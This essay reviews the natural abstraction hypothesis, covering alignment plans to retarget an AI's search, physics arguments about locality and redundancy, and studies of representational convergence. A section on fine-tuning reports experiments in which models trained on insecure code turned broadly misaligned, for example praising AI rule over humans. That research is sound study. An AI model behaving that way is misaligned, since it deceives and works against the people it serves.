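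*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural if efficient learning methods favour it more strongly and if it is easier to locate in an efficient model of the world. An AI will mostly use the most natural concept in each cluster, so the others matter less. But the post's author guesses that the most natural concept of human values is close to, but not the same as, the values we would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. A commenter pointed out that this seems to concede the objection. The reply may predict which concept an AI will use, but Steiner worries that this concept won't be the one people want.

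Ten bits are enough to single out one concept among a thousand. The main difficulty is obtaining the right ten bits, because similar concepts agree almost everywhere. Suppose two concepts of human values disagree about one situation in 10,000. A researcher would have to check about 30,000 random situations to have a 95% chance of finding a single disagreement. A powerful optimiser might find such situations much faster, because the plans that score highest on one concept are often unusual ones that score differently on the other.

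Steiner also worried about the opposite problem, that AI systems may learn too few abstractions, which *Take 5* calls laziness. Once a neural network has learned one way to solve a problem, learning a second doesn't improve its score, so training does little to encourage it. A network that can tell cows from camels by the grass in the background may never learn what a cow looks like. More varied training would help, since grass stops being useful once the pictures include cows on beaches. But it is hard to know in advance which shortcuts remain.

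### The number three and the green lines

No single object in a group of three reveals that there are three. This is a difficulty for the redundancy definition, because numbers are among the most widely shared concepts. One commenter on Harwood's essay cited the counting numbers as obvious proof that natural abstractions exist.

A partial solution is to look for the number in traces of the whole group. When three sheep walk through a gate, a shepherd's pebbles, a photograph and the tracks in the mud can each show that there were three. The number is then redundant across these records, even though no single sheep reveals it. But somebody still has to choose what to count. The logician Gottlob Frege observed that a pile of playing cards has no number until someone specifies whether to count cards or complete packs. Once they have, the answer no longer depends on them.

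Conversely, a natural latent may not look like a useful concept. Suppose Alice puts an arbitrary pattern of green lines in a painting, and Bob copies the lines into an otherwise unrelated painting. Either painting reveals the pattern, and the pattern accounts for everything the two have in common. It is therefore an exact natural latent, although hardly anyone would want a word for it.

One defence is that the example seems strange because of the objects it compares. If many artists copied Alice's lines, and business owners liked to hang these paintings while programmers preferred a different pattern, then the lines on someone's wall would give information about their job. The pattern would be worth remembering if it gave information about many other things in this way. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that a natural latent is a useful concept only if it also connects with things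 that an observer cares about or often encounters.

A reader of Wentworth and Lorell raised a related point about action. Many different sounds count as the word "stop", and a good summary of them would describe what they have in common. But the word is useful because people stop when they hear it. Likewise, someone who wants to turn a gear needs to know both that its parts move together and where to push it. If concepts are partly for acting on the world, they will depend on what an agent can do.

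### The plan to redirect an AI's search

Human values are the most important test for alignment, because one of Wentworth's hopes depends on finding them, or something close to them, inside an AI. In the "median happy trajectory" he describes in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), researchers first develop a theory of agency and abstraction good enough for reliable interpretability. They then look through an AI's concepts for a suitable target and "retarget the search", which means directing the AI's own problem-solving process at that target. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) keeps this outline and presents it as one of many possible plans that would need a theory of abstraction.

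A satellite navigation system shows how this might work. It has a map, a method for finding routes and a destination. Changing the destination sends the car somewhere else without changing the map or the method. Wentworth's plan similarly requires an advanced AI to have a general search process that can take different goals as input. It also requires the AI's concepts to include one that would be safe to use as the goal.

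In the discussion under the 2025 update, one reader doubted that an AI would share human concepts such as love, humour and perhaps consciousness, which may be natural for humans only because of how human minds work. An AI with a different architecture might describe every effect of love accurately without ever forming a simple concept that matches ours.

The same reader raised a deeper problem about reflection. People's values change as they learn and think, and the direction of change probably depends on their mental architecture too. To account for this, an AI without a human-like mind would need an indirect target, such as what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which alignment researchers call *coherent extrapolated volition*. It seems unlikely that an AI would form this concept merely by learning to predict the world, and even if somebody taught it the concept,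 it isn't clear how anyone would make its search process aim for it.

### Is there a place to put the goal?

Another reader doubted that an advanced AI would have anything like a destination field. Human values are spread across habits, principles, feelings and relationships, which all depend on the rest of the mind for their meaning, so changing them to something precise might be about as hard as building a new mind with the right values.

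In reply, a commenter pointed out that people can easily make plans for goals they don't have. A novelist can work out how a murderer would hide the evidence, and the plan may be nearly as good as one for the novelist's own goals. Anyone who solves a hard problem by breaking it into parts must also use the same thinking abilities on each part. This suggests that at least some of a mind's planning ability can serve almost any goal.

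The critic accepted this for a task lasting about ten minutes but still doubted it for one lasting decades. They gave the example of a clever person alone on an island for 50 years with plenty of supplies, and asked whether a small change to the person's brain could make them spend much of that time on one problem in number theory. To make progress, the person would have to keep asking new questions and judging which were worth pursuing. This habit would eventually lead them to ask why they were working on the problem. It is hard to stop them from asking this without damaging their ability to do mathematics.

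After thinking about such cases for a few hours, the critic had become somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, though not about giving an AI human values. The distinction between short tasks and lasting goals seems right. If a mind can aim at a temporary goal, that is good evidence that it has a reusable search process, but much weaker evidence that the whole mind has one replaceable goal.

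Byrnes's argument from February 2023 concerns the same weak point, and could hold even if values are a natural abstraction. He argues that an AI can only make discoveries by *trying* to, which requires it to notice what it doesn't understand, choose what to think about next and set itself intermediate goals. These abilities would also make it dangerous if it had the wrong motives. Alignment therefore still requires a way to control what the AI wants, which a theory of concepts doesn't provide by itself, because an AI could understand a value without being motivated by it.

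Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether advanced AI systems will have a replaceable goal. If they do, finding the right concept is a large part of the problem, and Wentworth's priorities make sense. If they don't, researchers could have a complete list of an AI's concepts and still not know how to direct its behavior toward any of them.

### Replies about human values

Values can be about natural abstractions without being natural abstractions themselves. Someone who wants their family to be safe has a preference about people, injuries and houses, all of which an AI might represent much as we do. How strong the preference is, and what the person would give up for it, could depend entirely on human biology and culture. The AI would then share the concepts needed to state human values, but would still have to learn the values from us.

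A more modest plan doesn't require human values. In a standard alignment test problem from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI must make a copy of a strawberry that is identical at the cellular level but not the molecular level. One commenter on Steiner's post argued that it would be enough for an AI to understand a technical task like this, avoid strange side effects and then shut down safely. People could use such systems to prepare for the harder problem. "Strawberry" and "cell" are much better candidates for natural abstractions than "what humanity would want on reflection". "Side effect" is a harder case, because every action has countless effects and only some matter to us.

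The strongest reply is that an AI that needs to predict humans must model what they want. In the pixel game, if the halves player and the rim player share a board, each has to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves. The players' goals also leave traces in the world. Suppose an observer sees boards, each finished perfectly by one of the two players. The two kinds of board differ in 18 of the 36 pixels, and the observer can tell who played from any one of these 18. Over those pixels, the player's identity is an exact natural latent, although the starting grid had none. Human values have left similar traces in laws, buildings and books, and an AI that learns from these has good reason to represent the values behind them.

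The traces do not determine how the values extend to new situations. On a 6 by 6 board, "white around the edge" and "white outside the central 4 by 4 square" are the same goal. On an 8 by 8 board they differ on 20 pixels, and no number of finished 6 by 6 boards could show which goal the player had in mind. Similarly, an AI could predict human behaviour very well in familiar conditions and still have learned the wrong version of human values for a future unlike anything in its data. A model that predicts people accurately must also include their mistakes and weaknesses, and people might not want a powerful AI to act on those.

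### Evidence from fine-tuning

Recent experiments on *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a small set of examples, provide some evidence in this debate. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code. On a selected set of questions, it did so about 20% of the time, for example by praising AI rule over humans, while the original model did not. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the model seems to have responded to the apparent bad faith rather than the security holes themselves.

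Later work looked for the cause inside the models. A network's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and a *direction* is a pattern of changes to that list. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a direction that was most active on text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Pushing the original model along this direction made it misbehave, and pushing a misbehaving model the opposite way reduced the misbehaviour. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues obtained a direction from a model that had learned to give bad medical advice. Removing the same direction also greatly reduced misbehaviour in versions of the model fine-tuned on different data.

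The same group's *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) comes closest to testing naturalness. The researchers tried to teach a model to give bad medical advice while behaving well otherwise. They succeeded only by adding a KL-divergence penalty for changes in its answers on other subjects. The general solution, behaving badly across subjects, fitted the training examples more efficiently and was more stable than the narrow one. "Behave badly" is apparently an easier concept for these models to use than "behave badly about medicine".

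This is good evidence that some language models have a compact representation of bad conduct that affects behaviour in many areas. It also makes it more plausible that researchers could find morally relevant concepts inside an AI and use them to change what it does. But the models had all learned from human writing, in which cruel characters are often dishonest too. The sceptics would expect the same result from their argument about a shared niche.

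A concept of bad conduct also differs from a concept of human values. A direction that separates a villain from a helpful assistant doesn't determine how to weigh freedom against safety, or what people would choose after long reflection. Wang and colleagues also found directions connected with sarcasm and satire that contributed to the misbehaviour, so even "bad conduct" may be several related concepts, as Steiner would expect. Most of these tests also measured answers to short questions, which is closer to redirecting the mathematician on the island for ten minutes than for 50 years.

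## Whether the physical world fixes the variables

Every formal version of the hypothesis starts from a list of variables, such as the layers in the telephone theorem, the patches that resampling redraws, or the two observables in the translation theorem. Someone could accept all the theorems and still object that the list is arbitrary. Any two minds in the same universe start from the same variables if physics determines the list, but their concepts may depend on which variables they choose if the choice is left to them.

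### Two particles, two descriptions

Suppose two particles move along a line, and their positions $X_1$ and $X_2$ are normally distributed with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. For normal variables with correlation $\rho$, the mutual information is

$$I(X_1;X_2) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$$

which is 1.2 bits here. Now describe the same particles by the sum and the difference of their positions. Anyone who knows the sum and the difference can work out the positions, so this description is just as complete. But the covariance of the sum and the difference is $\mathrm{Var}(X_1) - \mathrm{Var}(X_2)$, which is zero, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. The sum and the difference therefore share no information at all.

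Chan, Lang and Jenner raised this objection in 2023 with two particles that are always on the same side of a central point. The example extends to exact natural latents. Suppose the pair is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and each particle is equally likely to be anywhere within a metre of the centre on that side. The side is an exact natural latent over the two positions, because either position reveals it and the positions are otherwise unrelated. If the variables are instead the sum and difference of the positions, the sum still reveals the side but the difference gives no information about it. The only exact redund over the sum and difference is a constant. The sum and difference still share 0.44 bits of information, because the particles can be far apart only if their average is near the middle of their side, but no exact natural latent accounts for this shared information.

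### Wentworth's appeal to locality

Wentworth replied that physics provides a strongly preferred way to divide up the world, because interactions are local. In his view, it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space. An evolving animal's senses, for example, will not generally mix such patches. Observers may still describe the inside of each patch differently, but this doesn't matter, because reversibly relabelling a patch's states doesn't change mutual information. He added that the same argument applies to the resampling definition if one redraws small groups of variables together.

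Jenner was tentatively sceptical. Physicists often describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, which is reasonable but not local. He also pointed out that many local changes can add up to a non-local one. For example, in a row of a thousand particles, we can replace the second position with the sum of the first two, then the third with the sum of the first three, and so on. Each step only adds one variable to its neighbour, but the last variable is then the sum of all thousand positions, which is a thousand times the centre of mass.

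The centre of mass is a weaker counterexample than it seems. It describes a brick usefully because the brick's position is redundant across local patches. Every grain shows roughly where the brick is, and the centre of mass records this position once. The combined centre of mass of a brick, a cloud and a bird is not a useful description. This suggests that good non-local descriptions depend on abstractions that local ones have already revealed. However, this observation does not define a "reasonable" description, and Jenner's point about combining local changes shows why such a definition is hard to write.

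Locality also doesn't determine the size of the patches or where their boundaries go. The theorem that any mediator determines any redund helps with the boundaries. Suppose Alice divides a gas into cubes two centimetres wide, and Bob divides it into cubes one centimetre wide on a parallel grid that doesn't line up with hers. Each of Alice's cubes contains at least one whole cube of Bob's, so it reveals anything that every one of Bob's cubes reveals. A redund over Bob's cubes is therefore also a redund over Alice's, and any mediator between two of her cubes determines it. Bob's natural latents thus translate into Alice's with the usual error, even though they divided the gas differently.

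The converse can fail, because a large cube may determine things that a small one doesn't. For example, a patch of 100 atoms determines the temperature of a simple gas at 300 kelvin only to within about 25 degrees. So the exact boundaries matter much less than the size of the patches. The argument does not apply to non-local divisions, such as splitting the photograph of a bicycle into three colour images, because none of those images contains a complete patch of the photograph.

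### Redundant records in quantum physics

Physicists face a similar problem in explaining why people agree about what they see, even though quantum theory allows an object to be in a *superposition*, a combination of several states at once. According to *quantum Darwinism*, a theory Wojciech Zurek has developed since about 2000, people agree because an object's surroundings, such as the light that bounces off it, carry away many copies of certain facts about it. Different observers can then read different copies without disturbing the object or coordinating with one another, as *Functional Information in Quantum Darwinism* (2025) explains.

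Strasberg (2026), in *Redundant Records of the Past*, illustrates this with a system that has two states, 0 and 1, and an environment of four similar systems that all start at 0. The central system flips the others if it is in state 1 and leaves them alone if it is in state 0. If it starts in a superposition, the result is

$$c_0|00000\rangle + c_1|11111\rangle$$

and any one of the four now reveals its state. If both states are equally likely, one environmental system shares 1 bit with the central one, and two or three share no more than that. Physicists look for this plateau as a sign of redundancy.

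One definition of redundancy in this field closely matches the definition of a natural latent. It requires the joint state of the system and a large part of its environment to have the form

$$\rho = \sum_x p(x)\,\rho_S(x)\otimes\rho_1(x)\otimes\dots\otimes\rho_n(x)$$

where $\rho_j(x)$ is the state of fragment $j$ of the environment when the recorded fact is $x$. The product means that the fragments are independent given $x$, so $x$ is a mediator. The definition also requires a fragment's states for different values of $x$ to be perfectly distinguishable, so every fragment reveals $x$, which makes it a redund.

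The two theories also share some difficulties. Researchers have to decide how much of a fact a fragment must contain to count as a record, and *Functional Information in Quantum Darwinism* calls the usual thresholds, such as 95%, ad hoc. Quantum Darwinism also assumes that the environment is divided into fragments, and Strasberg takes this division as given, for instance by locality.

Strasberg also questions how common such copying is, because perfect quantum Darwinism requires finely tuned interactions and conflicts with the way large systems generally reach thermal equilibrium. He proposes looking instead for redundant records of the past, much as fossils record dinosaurs that no longer exist. His examples suggest that such records are more widespread and can form in systems that do reach equilibrium. This is encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis, since natural latents may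 also connect different times. But he warns that redundancy isn't enough for objectivity, because the records may change very quickly or be inaccessible to any real observer.

Related work tries to define the *branches* of a wavefunction, the parts of a quantum state that correspond to different outcomes, such as a detector clicking or not clicking. *Classical Branch Structure from Spatial Redundancy in a Many-Body Wavefunction* (2016) assumes only that space is divided into places. It proves that redundant local records then determine a preferred set of branches, provided that no two records of one fact together overlap every record of another fact. This is close to the result that Wentworth needs. *Classical branches and entanglement structure in the wavefunction of cosmological fluctuations* (2017) applies a similar approach to a model of the early universe, without assuming which quantities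 are important.

But someone has to choose a maximum size for the regions that hold the records. Riedel (2025), in *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!*, calls the need to choose a length scale a recurring theme. He reviews two definitions of branches based on how many elementary operations it takes to turn one state into another. Weingarten's definition gives a unique set of branches, but it has a free parameter that sets a length scale. Taylor and McCulloch's definition, from *Wavefunction branching* (2023), requires branches to be easy to tell apart and hard to recombine, but it sometimes allows several incompatible sets for the same state. Riedel also notes that the right variables change with conditions, for instance as the universe cools, and that choosing them still takes human expertise in each case.

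### Can physics supply the places too?

Some physicists want to derive the division into parts instead of assuming it. *Quantum Mereology* (2020) asks whether a system has a right division, given only its state, its space of possible states and its *Hamiltonian*, the operator that determines its energy levels and how it changes. According to *Locality from the Spectrum* (2017), the energy levels generally determine a division into locally interacting parts, if one exists. *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum* (2024) shows how a preferred division into two-state systems can emerge from the energy levels alone. However, *Wave packets from the spectrum* (2026) reports that most Hamiltonians have no exact local division, and suggests that the choice of division should also depend on the system's current state.

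*Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?* (2024) goes further and argues that any method based only on energy levels gives infinitely many divisions. Part of this disagreement seems to be about which divisions count as the same. Letting a division evolve for an hour under the Hamiltonian generally gives another one that is related to the energy levels in exactly the same way, and one can treat the two as equivalent or count them separately.

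Wentworth's hypothesis doesn't depend on the outcome of this argument, because our universe has local interactions, whatever the explanation, and every mind in it has to deal with them. Scale is a more serious problem for him, because the work on branches also assumes locality and still has to choose a scale.

### Variables that predict their own future

Physicists who study fluids choose variables by another criterion. *Hydrodynamic variables* are local averages of quantities that are conserved or nearly conserved, such as the density, momentum and energy in each small region. They have *closed* equations of motion, which means that their present values are enough to predict their later values, up to some noise, without tracking the molecules. Let $\Phi$ be the function that summarises a detailed state $x$, and let $K$ advance that state by one step. The summary is closed if there is a law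 $L$ such that

$$\Phi(K(x)) \approx L(\Phi(x))$$

A large-scale description is approximately closed if we get nearly the same answer whether we simulate every molecule and then summarise, or summarise first and then apply the large-scale law. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) uses exact or approximate closure to unify several theories of large-scale behaviour.

A reader of Chan and colleagues' article pointed out that physicists often consider this predictability the most important practical feature of hydrodynamic variables, but that Wentworth's posts didn't seem to mention it. Jenner recalled, with some uncertainty, Wentworth telling him that his own approach was deliberately different.

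In a gas at equilibrium, average energy meets both the redundancy and the prediction criteria. Wentworth and Lorell describe it as a natural latent between the gas's states at different times, and because it stays constant, it also predicts its own future value. But a quantity can be redundant without being predictive. If a million television screens show the same series of random coin tosses, you can learn the current toss from any screen, but it won't help you predict the next one.

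A quantity can also be predictive without being redundant. When a copper bar is hot at one end, the temperatures along its length obey a closed equation, but a short piece of the bar doesn't reveal how hot a distant piece is. Defining redundancy across time instead of space doesn't always make predictive quantities redundant. The position and speed of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction obey closed equations, but after a few minutes the marble is at rest at the bottom wherever it started, so its later state contains no record of its earlier one.

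A theory of concepts probably needs both redundancy, which helps explain how observers in different places can arrive at the same concept, and closure, which helps explain why the concept is useful for prediction. One proposal, which readers of Chan and colleagues' article also discussed, defines large-scale states as those that fit what observers can measure and whose future depends only on their present. The proposal treats the first condition as subjective and the second as objective, so on this view physics and the observer determine the variables together.

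### Finite distances and times

A theory based on the information that survives at infinite distance would not pick out even the speed of a gear, because noise erases information about that speed long before it could reach another galaxy. Chan, Lang and Jenner think that most interesting abstractions are lost with distance in the same way. They ask whether the world has clearly separate levels of abstraction or whether each level gradually blends into the next.

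Natural latents are an improvement here because they relate two specific observables at a specified distance and error, and don't require anything to last forever. Wentworth and Lorell expect good natural latents under *timescale separation*, when over some interval one part of a system almost certainly stays the same while the rest loses its dependence on its starting state, as in the earlier pair of bits.

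Now suppose instead that a system contains many yes-or-no facts that chance events gradually scramble, with lifetimes of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, up to several centuries. A fact's lifetime is the time its correlation with its starting value takes to fall to 37%. Whether we compare states an hour or a year apart, some facts will be partly scrambled. The latent is hard to recover from the later state if it includes these facts, and it leaves shared information unexplained if it omits them. For any latent made up of some of the system's facts, at least one of these two errors is about 0.9 bits or more. So the system has no good natural latent of that kind at any interval well inside the range of lifetimes.

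Some physical systems resemble this one. In an insulated copper bar a metre long, a temperature difference between the two ends fades over about 15 minutes. A pattern with ten times as many changes from warm to cool fades a hundred times faster, in about nine seconds, and there are many patterns in between. Other systems have large gaps. One commenter on *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts* observed that most everyday properties are conserved only under certain conditions. For example, a material keeps its colour as long as it doesn't melt or otherwise change phase. The commenter suspected that all information available at a distance is conserved only conditionally, but had not managed to prove it.

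*Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts* suggests identifying an abstraction by the changes that leave it recognisable. A flower is still the same flower after someone moves it or it wilts. This approach doesn't start with a list of variables, but someone still has to choose the changes. In the comments, Wentworth explained that a related idea had helped lead him to resampling. For a process that moves randomly from state to state, the conserved quantities correspond to *eigenvectors* with an eigenvalue of 1 in the table of transition probabilities. Each step multiplies a quantity's correlation with its starting value by the eigenvalue. In the earlier system of two bits, the perfectly copied bit has an eigenvalue of 1 and the noisy bit has an eigenvalue of 0.8.

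A quantity with an eigenvalue of 0.999 lasts for about a thousand steps. If a system has a few eigenvalues this close to 1 and all the others are much smaller, the same few quantities survive over a wide range of intervals. The physics determines whether such a gap between eigenvalues exists and where it lies. An observer's size and lifespan still affect which gap matters to them, but the same gap could matter to many different observers.

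### What Wentworth and Lorell say is missing

Natural latents can already help divide a system into parts. In an electronic circuit, for example, researchers can separate one wire or transistor from another by looking for components of the overall summary that are natural over different physical pieces. But *The Plan − 2025 Update* lists four further problems on the physical side.

Natural latents specify which information a summary must contain but not what form it should take. Chan and colleagues give the extreme example of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though its output contains all the information in its input. Two minds could therefore hold the same information about a gas, one as a temperature and the other as an unreadable code.

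Wentworth and Lorell also have no general account of laws. Their theory might identify pressure, volume and temperature as the right variables for a gas, but it wouldn't include the law that pressure times volume is proportional to temperature. Closure is relevant here because it requires a law relating summaries at different times.

It is also unclear why diagrams of parts and connections are useful in so many fields. Circuit diagrams and charts of software dependencies both consist of boxes joined by lines, which mathematicians call *string diagrams*. Wentworth and Lorell want to know whether every high-level description can take this form, and whether they can prove it. A reader suggested that human minds can't follow many interacting causes at once, so people only draw diagrams of things simple enough to fit. If so, the popularity of these diagrams is evidence more about people than about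 the world. The reader's example was methanol, which freezes at −98°C. No textbook has a diagram that explains why it isn't −96°C, because the diagram would need an enormous number of arrows. A simulation of the molecules gives the right answer, and textbooks explain the simulation's code instead. Another reader thought that rules of thumb might explain why the figure is −98 and not −108.

The fourth problem is how to fill in realistic detail from a summary. This is easy for an ideal gas, since the molecules are independent given the temperature. But the general features of a forest aren't enough to generate a realistic square metre of it by sampling each leaf separately. The leaves and roots have to fit those in the surrounding area, so one would first need a realistic boundary, and nobody knows how to generate one in general.

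Another suggestion is to avoid choosing variables by looking for computations that many hypotheses about the world share. A critic replied that combining low-level hypotheses in this way would produce broken concepts. The suggestion's proponent agreed that people don't form concepts like this in practice, and added that a final theory would need a weaker notion of sameness, so that "water" can remain the same concept after someone learns that water is H₂O.

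### Calculations on physical systems

The worked example in Wentworth and Lorell's paper is about coin flips, and their discussion of the gas contains no calculation. But an ideal gas is simple enough to calculate. Take two separate cubic centimetres of helium from the same container at ordinary pressure, each with about $2.5\times10^{19}$ atoms. Suppose an observer knows only that the temperature is between 250 and 350 kelvin, with all values equally likely. The energy of $n$ atoms reveals their temperature with a relative error of

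$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{3n}}$$

which here amounts to about 0.00000005 kelvin. The two samples share about 28 bits of information, all of it about the temperature.

Like the bias of Carol's coin, the exact temperature mediates perfectly, but no sample can determine it. Suppose the latent is the temperature of the first sample rounded to a thousandth of a kelvin. The second sample leaves less than 0.0002 bits of uncertainty about this latent, but the latent fails to account for about 12 of the 28 shared bits. Finer rounding again lets the latent account for more of the shared bits but leaves more uncertainty about it. So even temperature, the standard example, is not a natural latent to within a tenth of a bit. On the more lenient stochastic test, the exact temperature has an error of half a bit, less than 2% of the information the samples share.

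The translation guarantee is still very strong for the rounded temperature. If Bob's latent accounts for everything the two samples have in common, it determines the temperature to a thousandth of a kelvin with at most 0.0004 bits of uncertainty, no matter how alien his other concepts are. This calculation was easy because the atoms of an ideal gas are independent once the temperature is known. It provides little evidence about forests or living things, which would have to be simulated or measured.

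Experiments on rediscovering physical laws give some indirect evidence about where variables come from. SINDy, a method introduced by Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2016), takes measurements of a changing system and finds the few mathematical terms that best describe its motion. It has recovered the correct equations for several well-known systems, including chaotic ones, but the user has to supply the variables and a list of possible terms. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on thirty years of data about the Sun, planets and major moons, and extracted Newton's law of gravity from it. They didn't give the network the masses, but they built in Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that physics works the same way in every place and direction.

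Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose networks without such assumptions, and these did worse. The networks learned to predict orbits very accurately, but the force law the researchers extracted from one of them made no physical sense. That network had learned to predict familiar data accurately without learning the variables physicists use. This counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, although the training data may not have been varied enough to require Newton's law.

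A more favourable case is AI-Newton, a system that Fang and colleagues presented in 2025. It started with coordinates in space and time, geometric information and the settings of 46 simulated mechanics experiments, but no concept of mass, energy or force. It proposed its own concepts and kept those that led to simpler and more general laws. Some of them corresponded to mass and energy, and the system recovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravity. But the designers had provided the coordinates and the rules for what counts as a plausible concept. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the world favours certain summaries once an observer has a local description, but doesn't test whether the world determines that description. Recovering a known law also doesn't show how well the quantities in it mediate between different parts of a system.

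### What would settle the dispute

A detailed simulation of a system less tidy than a gas, such as a turbulent fluid or a growing plant, would be a much better test. Researchers could divide it into patches of many shapes and sizes, compare the patches over many distances and times, and calculate the best latent and its errors in each case. They should also try variables that mix distant places, to check that their method doesn't find natural latents everywhere.

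If Wentworth is right, the errors should usually be small compared with the information the patches share. The same few latents should also appear across wide ranges of patch size and time, and change sharply between ranges. If the best latent instead changes gradually with patch size, as in the system with facts of every lifetime, observers of different sizes would have different concepts, and locality would not be enough to make them agree.

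A theorem could also settle part of the question. It would have to show that when a system has local interactions and a clear gap between its fast and slow changes, all local divisions within some range of sizes have natural latents that approximately determine one another. The argument about Alice's and Bob's cubes proves this in one direction, from small patches to large ones. The other direction holds only if small patches reveal nearly everything that large ones have in common, which depends on the system.

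## Whether separately trained networks converge, and why

Calculations on gases and copper bars can show which summaries are available to a mind, but the universality hypothesis is also about which summaries minds learn. This is easiest to check in neural networks, because researchers can train many of them and record all their internal activity. Most recent comparisons between networks test a machine-learning conjecture that resembles Wentworth's but does not use his theorems.

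### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks with different architectures, training data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The title refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. Pictures and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the networks are supposedly recovering the reality that produces them.

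A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. Comparing two networks' lists number by number is useless, because the twelfth number in one has nothing to do with the twelfth in the other. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs each network treats as similar. They give both networks the same $n$ inputs and find, for each input $i$, the $k$ others with the closest embeddings. If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are these sets of neighbours, the score is

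$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Two networks that agree on every neighbour score 1, and two unrelated ones score $k/(n-1)$ on average. The same method can compare a vision model with a language model if one gets pictures and the other gets their captions.

The first experiment compared how 78 vision models represented 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 tasks had more similar representations, while the weak models differed from the strong ones and from each other. The 78 included a network with random weights and several trained on synthetic images, so part of the weak models' divergence may come from differences in training data.

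The second experiment used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and compared ten neighbours for each, so the chance score was about 0.01. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. But the score reached only 0.16, which means a picture and its caption typically shared one or two of their ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

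"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also gives a small example with colours. The researchers counted how often pairs of colours occur within four pixels of each other in ordinary photographs, then arranged the colours so that those that often occurred together were close. This arrangement resembles the way people perceive colours, as does one obtained from language models, which had only read the colours' names.

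### Correcting for chance and size

Better models are usually bigger, and size alone can raise a similarity score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways this happens.

One is width, the number of values in each embedding. It matters most for measures that use the similarities between all pairs of inputs, such as *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). If two networks each output $d$ random numbers for each of $n$ inputs, their expected CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.5 for a width of 1,024 and 0.8 for 4,096, although the networks have nothing in common. The neighbour score doesn't have this problem, because its chance level depends only on $k$ and $n$.

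The other is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 pairs, and the best of 576 scores will be high even if all of them are due to chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that each picture goes with the wrong one, and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles they find the threshold $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

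$$\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

or zero if the original score $s$ is below the threshold. A CKA of 0.85 sounds impressive, but if $\tau$ is 0.80, the corrected score is only 0.25.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original experiment's families. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Even where models matched on which inputs were neighbours, they did not match on the distances between them. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other.

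Huh and colleagues had already seen only a weak trend with CKA, and chose the neighbour score partly for that reason. They argued that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Their argument seems reasonable, but the evidence for convergence then depends heavily on one type of measure, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also points out.

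### Ten neighbours among fifteen million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that 1,024 pictures are too few to test anything but broad categories. If a collection contains only two cars, the first car's nearest neighbour will be the second car in both networks, because nothing else is as similar. In a much larger collection, the nearest neighbour in the vision network may be a car in the same pose, while in the language network it may be a caption about the same model of car.

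They kept the original 1,024 pictures as queries but searched for each network's nearest neighbours in larger and larger collections. When the collection grew to 15 million, the score for pictures and captions fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. The score for pictures and captions stayed stable only when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection's size. Ten out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original experiment had measured agreement on broad categories.

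The score can fall even when two networks have the same concepts. Two slightly inaccurate copies of the same map will differ on which village is closest once the gaps between villages are smaller than the copying errors. But networks of the same kind scored far higher on the same collections, so such errors can't explain most of the difference between pictures and text.

The captions may have left out too much. Huh and colleagues found that longer captions improve agreement, but when Koepke and colleagues tested captions of up to 500 words, agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Vision and language models reached 51–58% of the agreement that two vision models reach with each other on a measure that ranks all the distances between pictures, and 83–92% on CKA, which depends mostly on a few broad directions of variation.

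The trend with ability has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, many newer than those in the original study, against the same vision model. When ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted the newer models' agreement with the vision model less accurately than guessing their average would have. The trend partly continued for two older measures of language ability, which are closer to predicting text. Using larger versions of the vision model didn't change these results, but nobody has yet repeated the test with much better language and vision models.

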